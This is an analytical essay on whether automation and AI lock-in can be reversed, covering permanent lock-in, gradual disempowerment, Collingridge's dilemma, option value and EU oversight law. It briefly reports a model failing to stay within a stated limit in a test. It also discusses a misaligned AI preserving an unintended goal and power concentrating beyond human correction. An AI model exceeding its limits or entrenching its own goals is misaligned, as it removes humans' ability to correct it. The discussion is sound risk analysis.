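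Finally, there may be nobody with both the power and a reason to order a return to human control. In England and Australia, pupils, voters, lawyers and judges could put pressure on the people in charge. Competitors in different countries may have no shared authority that could make them all go back together. In the scenario of gradual disempowerment, institutions slowly stop needing human participation. If the people who want human control have lost their influence in this way, their skills would be of little use to them.

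None of the reversals met these conditions. The exam model was new, Robodebt had left its experts in place, and the sailors had never stopped steering. These cases show that some moves to automation can be reversed, but they are a favourable sample, because historians can only study reversals where reversal was possible. The one-way argument is most plausible for a system that has worked well for thirty years, in a field where nobody has trained since, and that provides something people cannot go without for a week. The owners of such a system would have had little reason to test whether they could go back.

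## Could an automated system stay in place for ever?

Many lock-ins have ended even though the people in them could not coordinate a change. Rival technologies appeared, as digital cameras did for film. Equipment wore out, so its owners had to choose again. People who had built careers around a system retired or died. Wars, court rulings and new laws forced changes that the system's owners had resisted. Some writers on AI argue that advanced systems could remove most of these causes of change, and that an arrangement they helped set up could last for millions of years.

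These writers use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky applies it to a society where the people in power or the dominant ideology stay fixed indefinitely, possibly for billions of years. "Permanent lock-in" is a clearer name, because the claim is about how long an arrangement lasts, regardless of how hard it would be for users to leave.

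### Why past rulers could not make things permanent

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies as they were. Karnofsky, who has written essays on how AI could make this the most important century in history, gives several reasons why they failed. Rulers died, and much changed when power passed to someone else. New generations had different values. Governments could not watch everything, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Most elected governments also try to improve their societies rather than keep them as they are.

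He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these causes of change. His most extreme example is a society of digital people, human-like minds that run on computers. They would not age, and whoever controlled the servers could monitor their whole environment and reset it if anything important changed. Nobody has built such a mind, so the example illustrates what he thinks is possible in principle but offers little evidence of what is likely.

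Karnofsky names one more cause of change, attack by other societies, and expects technology to have less effect on it. Removing most causes of change would make an arrangement last much longer, but it would still be far from permanent. Suppose that six causes each have a 0.5 percent chance of ending an arrangement in any given year. The arrangement would then last about 34 years on average. If technology removed five of the causes, the average would rise to 200 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk would have to fall below about one in 1.4 million a year.

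### Copying a goal exactly

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reduce the risk that far. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any goal perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue that goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim is about what would be technically possible, so it could be true even if nobody ever tried.

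Storing the goal is the easiest step to defend. Computers store information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and can repair a damaged bit by comparing several copies and using the majority value. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and the copies are compared and repaired once a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With 21 copies, at least 11 would have to flip, so a text of a billion bits would have less than one chance in a trillion of picking up an error in a million years.

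The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a fault in the repair program could damage all of them at once. Keeping copies far apart protects against local disasters but helps less against someone with permission to change every copy. Error correction guards against accidental changes, but people have changed most constitutions deliberately.

A perfectly preserved text also has to guide decisions in situations its writers never imagined. The benefits program described earlier, for example, went wrong because its definition of living alone never changed. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving a mind as well as a text. The institution could store an AI that understood the founders' intentions, or a simulation of a founder's brain, then restart it from its original state and ask what the goal implies in the new case.

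The restarted mind would know nothing of what had happened since its creation. Somebody would have to brief it, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its answer. If the institution let the mind keep learning instead, its judgement might drift. Comparing the experienced version with fresh copies would reveal some drift, but it would also flag cases where the experienced version had learned something true. This trade-off is hard to avoid with present models because their goals are not stored separately, where developers could protect them while the rest of the model learned.

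### The assumption that AI can be aligned

The institution's founders would also need to align AI with their chosen goal, which means making it reliably pursue that goal. Developers cannot yet do this with confidence. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within a stated limit during a test, which is much easier than pursuing a subtle goal for a million years.

If alignment fails, the founders do not get the future they chose, but everyone else may still be unable to change the outcome. An AI with an unintended goal could protect that goal by the same methods of copying and repair. It would also face the founders' problem of making sure that its copies and successors kept the goal. The alignment assumption therefore matters more to who decides what becomes permanent than to whether permanence is possible, provided that some AI can solve this problem for itself.

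### The power to prevent interference

Even a perfectly stable institution will fall if a stronger one attacks it. In Finnveden and colleagues' central case, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and equip it to defend itself. Such an agreement would be very hard to reach, given how little governments have agreed on autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky suggests other ways in which military competition might end. AI could speed up research so much that a developer a few months ahead would gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and enough power to rule everyone else. The major powers might foresee this and divide up territory in space, promising never to attack one another. Space settlements might also be much easier to defend than to attack. All three are guesses about technology that does not exist. In 2026 several companies sell similar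 models, which is weak evidence against a lead of that size, though his argument concerns a period of much faster progress.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed Karnofsky's point on his blog, Overcoming Bias, arguing that competition would continue. Karnofsky replies that continued competition could itself have a predictable result. If digital beings had full control of their surroundings except for the threat from rivals, the most ambitious and hardest-working might fill most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. In the terms used earlier for e-mail, only the individual governments would be replaceable, and the type of society would stay the same.

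He also argues that permanent lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that keeps its future open can still choose lock-in later, but cannot undo it once it is permanent. It is therefore an absorbing barrier like the one in Arthur's model. If an open society had a 5 percent chance of closing itself off in each century, it would have about a 36 percent chance of remaining open after 2,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance after 10,000. These figures assume that the risk stays constant. If it started at 5 percent and halved each century, the society would have a better than 90 percent chance of never closing itself off.

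Karnofsky considers this a weak point in his case. He calls his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it, but argues that most of his thesis would hold without it. Even if nothing becomes permanent, he argues, this could still be the last century in which people shape the transition to a world run by something other than humans. His doubts are reasonable. Exact copying is well understood, but the argument also depends on lasting interpretation, successful alignment and the end of outside threats, and nobody has practical experience of any of these on the scale required.

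### Institutions that no longer need people

The institution in *AGI and Lock-In* has founders who want it to last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different, unplanned route, which they call gradual disempowerment. Each organisation replaces people with AI wherever AI does the work better or more cheaply, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as a result. This requires neither AI that seeks power nor a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

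*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks the argument into six claims. The first is that large systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests. Voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking help to keep them aligned. AI could weaken this reliance without anyone repealing a law or cancelling an election.

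Suppose, for example, that a state raises 80% of its revenue by taxing wages. If everyone stopped working, it would lose that 80%, so it has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies later provide 90% of revenue and wages 10%, a general strike would cost the state only 10% of its revenue. Citizens could still vote, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring their wishes between elections.

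Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area also weaken people's defences in another. If voters asked the state to protect their jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, and AI could make that influence more effective. An organisation that refused to automate would fall behind those that automated. Kulveit and colleagues expect the eventual loss of human influence to be global and permanent.

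The argument doesn't establish that institutions will stop serving people when they need them less. States pay pensions to people who have stopped working, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners vote, and that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and still needed its workers afterwards. These examples suggest that institutions can go on serving people for some time after the economic need for them shrinks, but they don't show what would happen if machines did nearly all the work.

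People might also lose power without becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost most of their political power as industry grew, yet their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did. People could live on shares in an economy run by AI, as pensioners live on their savings. But the aristocrats' descendants kept a vote and the protection of courts, whereas shareholders in an automated economy would depend on laws that they might no longer have the power to defend.

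### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and say little about how people notice a harmful trend and organise against it. He thinks they give technology too active a part, treat the public as onlookers, and assume that AI-assisted security forces would keep any revolution in check.

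Jedlička can point to many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the machine breakers were.

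However, resistance does not always lead to reversal. Jedlička accepts that the machine breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and textile factories went on mechanising. He also expects some people to defend AI. Employees of AI companies and others whose income depends on it could form a bloc, while other people might grow attached to AI companions. The users who persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o were a small example. So the social reactions that he says other writers ignore could strengthen a lock-in as well as break it.

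His argument about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the idea of a permanent, worldwide outcome. The European Union has stricter rules on AI than the United States, and China's government controls both the technology and public discussion of it more tightly. If one large region kept people in important roles, it could preserve skills and institutions that others had lost, as doctors in Soviet Georgia preserved the use of bacteriophages. But the region would need to withstand competition from the rest, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that competition to defeat resistance. Neither side measures how much a country would lose by holding out.

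Jedlička's own proposal is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to advance so fast that ordinary forecasts fail. A social singularity would come from people expecting that point. They might protest, pass laws or go to war early enough to delay or prevent the technology, in which case their belief in the forecast would have made it false. He does not claim to know when this might happen or how it would turn out. He says a failed uprising could even strengthen the existing order for decades.

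He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that societies' past escapes from technological traps do not guarantee another. His critique gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power gradually and without interruption, but it does not establish whether they would react while they could still do something about it.

### How much dependence exists already

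In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and states. They define it as excessive reliance on AI that erodes people's skills, reduces their ability to function independently, and leaves them exposed when AI systems fail or come under someone else's control. They say a service failure or an international conflict could make it far worse.

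Detailed scenarios illustrate the danger, from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure. A scenario can show how one problem might lead to another, but it is not evidence that the process has started. The claim that lock-in is "in progress" needs observational evidence, which is much stronger for individuals than for societies or states.

The Polish colonoscopy results are the best-known evidence that individuals lose skills, subject to the doubts already described. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also reports that law professors in Illinois found that students who used chatbots were more likely to make critical errors. Errors made while using a chatbot do not show that the students had lost a skill, since they might do well without it.

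*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models how lost skill could keep people dependent on a tool. It divides the tool's benefit into a part that is the same for every worker and a part that grows with the worker's expertise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker produces 40 units alone, and a tool adds 10 units plus half of whatever the worker could produce alone. The total is 70. If years of using the tool reduce the worker's own ability to 16, the total falls to 34, which is less than the original 40. Giving up the tool would leave only 16, so the worker would keep using it even though it had made them worse off, at least until they had time to retrain. A real tool, however, might improve faster than its users' skills declined.

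*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and Chugh, 2025) examines a society-wide loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. In records of how people used GPT models, the study found sudden and lasting falls in the diversity of ideas after new versions appeared. This fits the proposed loop, but the falls could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or tasks, and the data cannot show that a belief has become permanent.

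The mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* does produce lasting error. A group shares its beliefs with an AI, and the outcome depends on

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂,

where N is the number of agents and the two λ terms measure how far people and the AI trust each other. At 0.9, the simulated groups moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every one of them settled on a false belief. With 101 agents, the threshold of 1 comes when both levels of trust are 0.1. With about a million, trust of 0.001 is enough. Large groups are therefore very fragile in the model, perhaps more than real ones, whose members can also check many beliefs against the world without asking an AI.

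Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) raise a similar concern in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, public knowledge collapses if it falls below a tipping point. According to MIT's summary, they recommend a moratorium on agentic AI until that knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. In this model, then, a society can still recover if it is willing to stop using agentic AI for a while.

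The evidence is thinnest for states. The US defence department's attempt to replace Claude tested its dependence on one supplier, but not on language models in general. It therefore did not settle whether delegation remains reversible in practice, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as the relevant question.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-led research

AI companies are among the organisations delegating most quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

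The figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. They suggest rapid delegation, but they do not measure how hard it would be to reverse. People led nearly all of this work in February, so the company probably still has most of the knowledge needed to do it without Claude. A trial period without Claude would give better evidence of lock-in, because it would show how much research slowed and whether newer employees could do tasks they had only ever supervised.

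These figures matter more than similar ones from, say, an accountancy firm because of the kind of work involved. If AI designs its successors with little human involvement, people could lose influence over the systems that other organisations depend on. That would bring the gradual route closer to the one in *AGI and Lock-In*, because the goals of one generation of AI could shape the next. Supervision can prevent this only if supervisors understand the work well enough to reject it.

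### AI as a cause of change

AI may also make it easier to leave old systems, as it did in the 11-day port of Bun from one programming language to another. Inexpensive help with rewriting programs and relearning lost skills would lower many of the switching costs that sustain ordinary lock-ins.

Whether AI has this effect depends partly on how people use it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI could tie scientists more tightly to their existing theories and methods. For example, if AI mainly speeds up drug discovery within the current framework, that framework becomes more productive and scientists give up more by leaving it.

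Suppose a research group produces 10 useful results a year and would need five years without results to develop a different approach. It would lose 50 results by switching. If AI doubles the output of the old approach but doesn't shorten the development of the new one, the loss rises to 100. If AI doubles the output and also cuts the development time to one year, the loss is only 20. The warning is therefore right only where AI helps the established approach much more than its rivals. This may be common, because established fields have more data to train on and more money to spend.

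Making systems easier to change does less to prevent permanent lock-in of the kind Karnofsky describes, because it helps people leave a system only if nobody has both the power and the wish to stop them. A government that wanted to stay in power could use the same tools to repair its systems, retrain its officials and respond to unrest.

### Rights that nobody could repeal

Permanence would have obvious attractions in some cases, such as a ban on slavery that no future government could repeal. Karnofsky finds permanent lock-in frightening by default, but thinks some kinds, such as lasting protection of human rights, could be good.

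Earlier generations were also confident about their values. A slave-owning society that could make its laws permanent might have protected slavery as a property right. A modern list of rights could contain errors that are just as hard for its drafters to see. Rules that protect people's ability to find mistakes, such as a rule against banning criticism, seem safer to make permanent than detailed instructions about how to live. These rules still need interpretation, and a court could keep every word of a right to criticise while narrowing what counts as criticism.

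Enforcement is another problem, because an institution able to guarantee a right for ever would have to resist every future government, army and majority that wanted to remove it. The same power would make a permanent dictatorship possible. Karnofsky's most open future, in which societies remain free to change in unpredictable ways, may need a similar guarantee, because he thinks people might have to take specific measures to stop anyone from closing it off. Those measures would be safer if many separate institutions shared their enforcement, but the guarantee would then last only as long as enough of those institutions kept enforcing it.

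## What it is worth to keep a way back, and how to build one

Everyone who buys or builds a technical system decides, deliberately or not, how hard it will be to leave. Keeping a way back costs money, and the owner may never use it. Its value depends on how much people can learn after they have started and whether they can still act on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". In 1900 a city could easily have banned the few cars on its streets, but nobody could have described the smog and traffic that might have justified a ban.

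Collingridge did not expect much from better forecasting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace his view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that error is unavoidable and that people make progress by finding and correcting it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called such choices corrigible, and he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because its owner would lose less by abandoning it.

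Collingridge studied tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that large technologies are hard to correct because they take a long time to build, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Small units are easier to correct but give up economies of scale.

Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity supply. It could build one large power station for 1,000 million, or ten small ones for 120 million each, which is 1,200 million in all. If demand stops growing halfway, the region can stop after five small stations and spend only 600 million, but the large station would still cost the full 1,000 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance that demand stops halfway is greater than one in three.

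Planners may underestimate that chance because their own decisions affect demand. Fearing a shortage, they forecast high growth and build large power stations, and consumers then find uses for the extra power. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The forecast then seems to have been right, although people might have managed with less power if the region had built less.

### Criticisms of Collingridge

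Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge never specified what he meant by "early" and "late" in his dilemma. They also warn that people who applied his criteria strictly might stop developing new technologies altogether. Almost any useful system accumulates dependencies, so a rule against everything that might become hard to change would exclude most worthwhile systems. His criteria work better for comparing two ways of doing a job than for deciding whether to do it at all.

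Liebert and Schmidt also question the claim that people know too little at the start. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the beginning, and people can debate that purpose before they know the effects. For example, a government can decide whether it wants a system for recognising faces in crowds before it knows how accurate the system will become.

Experience suggests the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new technology may carry familiar risks. A new kind of engine still produces exhaust gases that chemists understand, so regulators can set limits without waiting decades for evidence. Regulators often act late, as they did with cars, but industrial countries have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution. The article adds that this delay is acceptable only if the environment does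 not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

The article also disputes Collingridge's view of nuclear power, which he considered the clearest case of the dilemma. Engineers can build reactors with several layers of protection, and a few expert organisations run all the plants and can learn from each other's failures. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected deaths from it round to zero, although the evacuation around Fukushima killed about 50 people. This is good evidence that people can control the risks of a large, inflexible technology, but not that a country could cheaply give one up.

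According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions, so the successes with exhaust gases and reactors may not carry over to it.

Genus and Stirling raise two further problems. Climate change may require fast, large-scale changes, which fit badly with Collingridge's preference for small steps. He also wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence. The second problem can make the whole approach fail. The Post Office could have corrected a false shortfall in a subpostmaster's account at almost no cost, but the people who knew about the error could not make it do so.

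### The value of choosing later

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when people know more, and economists can put a number on it. The idea appeared independently in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a wilderness. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot restore it, but a government that waits may learn how much people value the valley and can still build the dam later. This makes waiting worth more than comparing average costs and benefits would suggest, even to someone who does not mind taking risks. The OECD explains that the argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

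Suppose an organisation is considering automation over two periods. Automation has a 60 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10 in each period and a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 10 in each. The organisation learns which after one period of use. Manual work yields 0, and going back to it is free if it is possible.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate for good | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 2 | 4 |
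| Wait while others try it | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
| Automate with a way back | 2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 8 |
| Wait when nobody else tries it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An organisation that automates permanently gains 2 on average in each period. If it waits and watches others, it gains nothing in the first period. In the second, it automates only if the others have succeeded, so it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 and no risk of loss. If it automates with a way back, it gains 2 on average in the first period, then keeps the automation only if it works.

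Waiting is a poor choice if an organisation can learn whether a system works for it only by using the system itself. If it waits, it knows no more in the second period than in the first, and has given up one period's average gain. This situation may be common with AI, because a tool that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients and records.

Automating for good is worth 4, and keeping a way back raises that to 8. An organisation that can learn from others could get 6 by waiting, so it should pay at most 2 for the way back. If it cannot learn from others, its best alternative is to automate for good, so it can pay up to 4.

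Going back usually also has a cost, c, when it happens. Automating with a way back is then worth 8 − 0.4c, because the organisation has a 40 percent chance of needing to go back. When c is 5, this equals the value of waiting for others. When c is above 10, the organisation would accept the second-period loss rather than go back, so the way back is worth nothing.

Estimates of option value can differ because economists use the term for two different comparisons. The OECD describes the environmental economics measure as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, this is the value of waiting with information (6) minus the value of waiting without it (2), which is 4. Investment analysts usually subtract the value of committing now (4) from the value of waiting with information (6), which gives 2. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in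 Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two approaches are related.

Reversibility can justify acting sooner. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that if a firm can fully undo an investment, uncertainty about the future has no effect on when it should invest. The firm only has to ask whether the investment pays now. The organisation in the example expects to gain 2 in the first period, so if it could reverse the decision at no cost, it should start at once.

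The value of a way back also depends on how likely the system is to fail. In the example, it equals 10 times the chance of failure, so it falls from 4 to 1 when that chance drops from 40 to 10 percent. Managers who are too confident in a system will therefore spend too little on being able to leave it.

The example optimistically assumes that one period settles the matter and that the organisation then acts on the evidence. Some harms take decades to appear, and people who profit from a system may read unclear evidence in its favour. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the researchers Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found this with fisheries. The officials behind Robodebt carried on for two years after a tribunal had rejected their method.

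### When to adopt AI that keeps improving

A system can also disappoint its owner because a better one comes along. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that expects AI to improve and must choose between deploying it fully, running a pilot and waiting. Full deployment earns money at once but has a large cost that the firm cannot recover. A pilot costs little and earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to use AI by running it. Firms that pilot or wait can see how far AI has improved before deciding whether to deploy it fully.

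The model's most useful parameter is ρ (rho), the share of later progress that an installed system captures without another large, unrecoverable payment. If AI's capability is m₀ today and M in the next period, a firm that deploys now will then have a capability of

m₀ + ρ(M − m₀).

Suppose capability rises from 1 to 1.8. A firm that has built its procedures around the quirks of one model might have a ρ of 0.2 and reach only 1.16. A firm that can replace the model without changing anything else might have a ρ of 0.8 and reach 1.64.

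The expected value of deploying now is

D = A k₀ m₀ − I + δ A (k₀ + d) [m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)].

Here A is the economic importance of the task, k₀ is the firm's present skill at using AI, I is the cost of deployment, d is the additional skill the firm gains by using the system, δ discounts later income, and μ is the average forecast for M. Tewari's illustrative values are A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, I = 2, δ = 0.95, m₀ = 1 and d = 0.2. With μ = 1.8 and ρ = 0.2, the value of deploying is 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16, or about −0.098.

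| Expected future capability (μ) | Share captured (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Tewari's main result is that faster progress can make a firm delay full deployment while making a pilot more attractive. When ρ is 0.2 and expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of deploying rises slightly, but the value of the pilot rises far more, because a firm that ran the pilot can adopt the better AI in full, while one that deployed early captures only a fifth of the improvement.

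The same formula gives the share of progress that a system must capture for immediate deployment to be the best choice. That share is about 66 percent when expected capability is 1.4, 48 percent at 1.8 and 73 percent at 2.4. It falls at first because moderate progress gives a flexible early system more improvement to capture, then rises because rapid progress favours the pilot even more.

These figures illustrate the model and do not estimate what any real firm would gain. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments the paper's themes could affect. The main model also leaves out competitors, although a short extension shows that a firm will deploy earlier if it would lose customers by waiting.

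A bigger limitation for studying reversal is that installed AI never does net harm in the model. It can only become outdated or fail to repay its cost, so the firm never has a reason to return to human work. Its pilot also builds skill at using AI, not at working without it. A high ρ therefore protects a firm from being locked in to this year's AI, but could leave it just as dependent on AI in general.

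### Measures that make leaving easier

The measures below weaken different causes of lock-in, so an organisation needs to know which one it faces before paying for a remedy.

| Measure | What it weakens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open standards | Dependence on one supplier | Dependence on the type of system |
| Replaceable parts | Dependence on one component | Dependence on the connections between parts |
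| Limited scale | Increasing returns and the growth of dependencies | Dependence among existing users |
| Documentation and review dates | Loss of knowledge and outdated rules | The cost of making the change |
| Staged release | Commitment before faults appear | Lock-in after full release |
| Practised fallback staff | Loss of skill and of teachers | Competition, and work too fast for people |

**Open standards** let customers leave a supplier without losing contact with everyone else. Kuilman suggests that governments could require them. They also slow improvement, because many organisations have to agree on a change and then adopt it. For example, end-to-end encryption, which stops providers from reading messages, has never become routine in e-mail, partly because the sender's and the recipient's software must both support it.

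**Replaceable parts** let engineers change one piece of a system without changing the rest. Almada recommends that regulators require such designs, along with automatic records of what a system does, so that engineers can trace a fault to its source. These designs can be slower and more complicated, and staff may have to rewrite their instructions whenever they replace an AI model. In Tewari's example with an expected capability of 1.8, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.456 to the value of deploying. But the firm could already get 0.117 from a pilot, so it should pay no more than 0.241 for the extra flexibility.

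**Limited scale**, Kuilman's most unusual proposal, would cap the number of users on a platform so that fewer people and organisations come to depend on it. A cap could also stop one service from taking the whole market, much as two technologies can coexist in Arthur's model when further adopters bring no further benefit. But it would mean turning people away, including some who may want to join because their friends are already there. Kuilman accepts that some services are worth having on a large scale and does not say what the right size would be.

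His proposals can also conflict. If ten small messaging services follow one open standard, each may stay below its cap while the standard reaches everyone.

**Documentation and review dates** deal with rules that remain after the reasons for them are gone. Almada proposes shared stores of knowledge about old technologies, so that this knowledge is not lost when their makers retire. He also suggests regulators could require designers to keep checking a system for problems and to recall software that poses unacceptable risks. He notes that the European Union's draft AI Act provided for periodic reviews of whether the law was still working.

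A public office could apply the same idea to its own code by giving each rule a date by which a named official must compare it with current law. Such a review could have caught the outdated definition of living alone in the benefits program. Reviewing 2,000 coded rules every four years, at half a day each, would take 250 working days a year, a little more than one full-time employee's time. The office would still need money to fix any problems found. If a review is missed, triggering a warning is safer than switching the rule off, which could stop people's payments.

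**Staged release** means giving a system to a few users first and adding more if it works. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including anyone affected, one with 10,000 has a 63 percent chance, and one with 100,000 will almost certainly include someone. The stages therefore have to grow large to reveal rare faults, but each stage delays the benefits for everyone else. Tewari adds that a firm should decide in advance which results would lead it to expand a pilot and which would end it. Otherwise a pilot can continue for years without settling whether to expand or stop. Replacing an old system gradually offers similar protection, but it means running two systems at once.

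**Fallback staff** need regular practice on real work, such as handling one case in ten without the machine. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much practice is enough. An organisation can test whether its staff get enough by switching the system off for a day during a quiet period and recording how much work they complete and how many mistakes they make.

A company sees the cost of fallback staff every year but benefits from them only in an emergency. Suppose they cost the company 1 a year, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a failure that would cost it 30 without them. They save the company 0.6 a year on average, less than they cost, so it will probably let them go. If the same failure would also cost the public 40, the average saving rises to 1.4, and society would gain from keeping them. This is a good reason for regulators to require fallback staff where failures harm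 outsiders.

### Objections to keeping a way back

A measure that prevents one lock-in can create another. Engineers can prepare for this by giving a standard a version number, but that may not be enough. Every message on the internet begins with the version of the Internet Protocol it uses, yet the move from IPv4 to IPv6 has been slow. To make the move easier, old and new devices would have needed a way to communicate directly, and the designers of IPv4 would have had to provide for it before they knew what the new version would look like.

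Limited scale and staged release have a different problem, because some harms appear only when a technology is widespread. A navigation app that sends one driver down a quiet street saves that driver time, but sending thousands there creates a traffic jam. Kuilman makes the same point about carbon dioxide from cars and admits that limiting a technology's scale could hide such problems. A small trial can reveal faults in a product, but not all the effects of widespread adoption. People can partly make up for this by modelling large-scale use and slowing growth enough to measure each increase, but they will still have to make some decisions without the evidence they would like.

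An easy way back can also weaken commitments that other people rely on. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms usually cannot recover what they invest, which makes them especially sensitive to risk. He connects policies for encouraging investment with stability and credibility. Suppose a wind farm costs 100 and earns 15 a year for ten years under a government subsidy, a total of 150. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the government will cancel the subsidy for good, and the farm earns nothing without it, the expected income falls to about 54. Because that is less than the cost, nobody would build the farm, even though the government might never have cancelled the subsidy.

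The southern railways had the same problem in 1886. None would have altered its wagons in advance if its neighbours could easily have withdrawn in May. But to be useful, a commitment only has to last long enough for others to recover what they spend in reliance on it. A government could guarantee the subsidy for farms already built and keep the right to refuse new ones, which would preserve much of its freedom without frightening off investors. This compromise works less well when the existing equipment is causing the harm.

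### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can override them. These include many systems that employers use to choose staff or that public bodies use to decide on benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its outputs, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

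These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares owners an expensive conversion, but it also gives a private company a reason to leave an old system's design unchanged, because improving it could bring the system under the new rules.

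Article 14 does not require anyone to keep enough staff to do the work while the system is off. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

Other European laws fill part of this gap. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has let people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation must therefore have staff who can reconsider these decisions, but it needs only enough of them to handle the requests it receives. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to prepare and test plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical work. A bank can meet that requirement by planning to move from one AI supplier to another.
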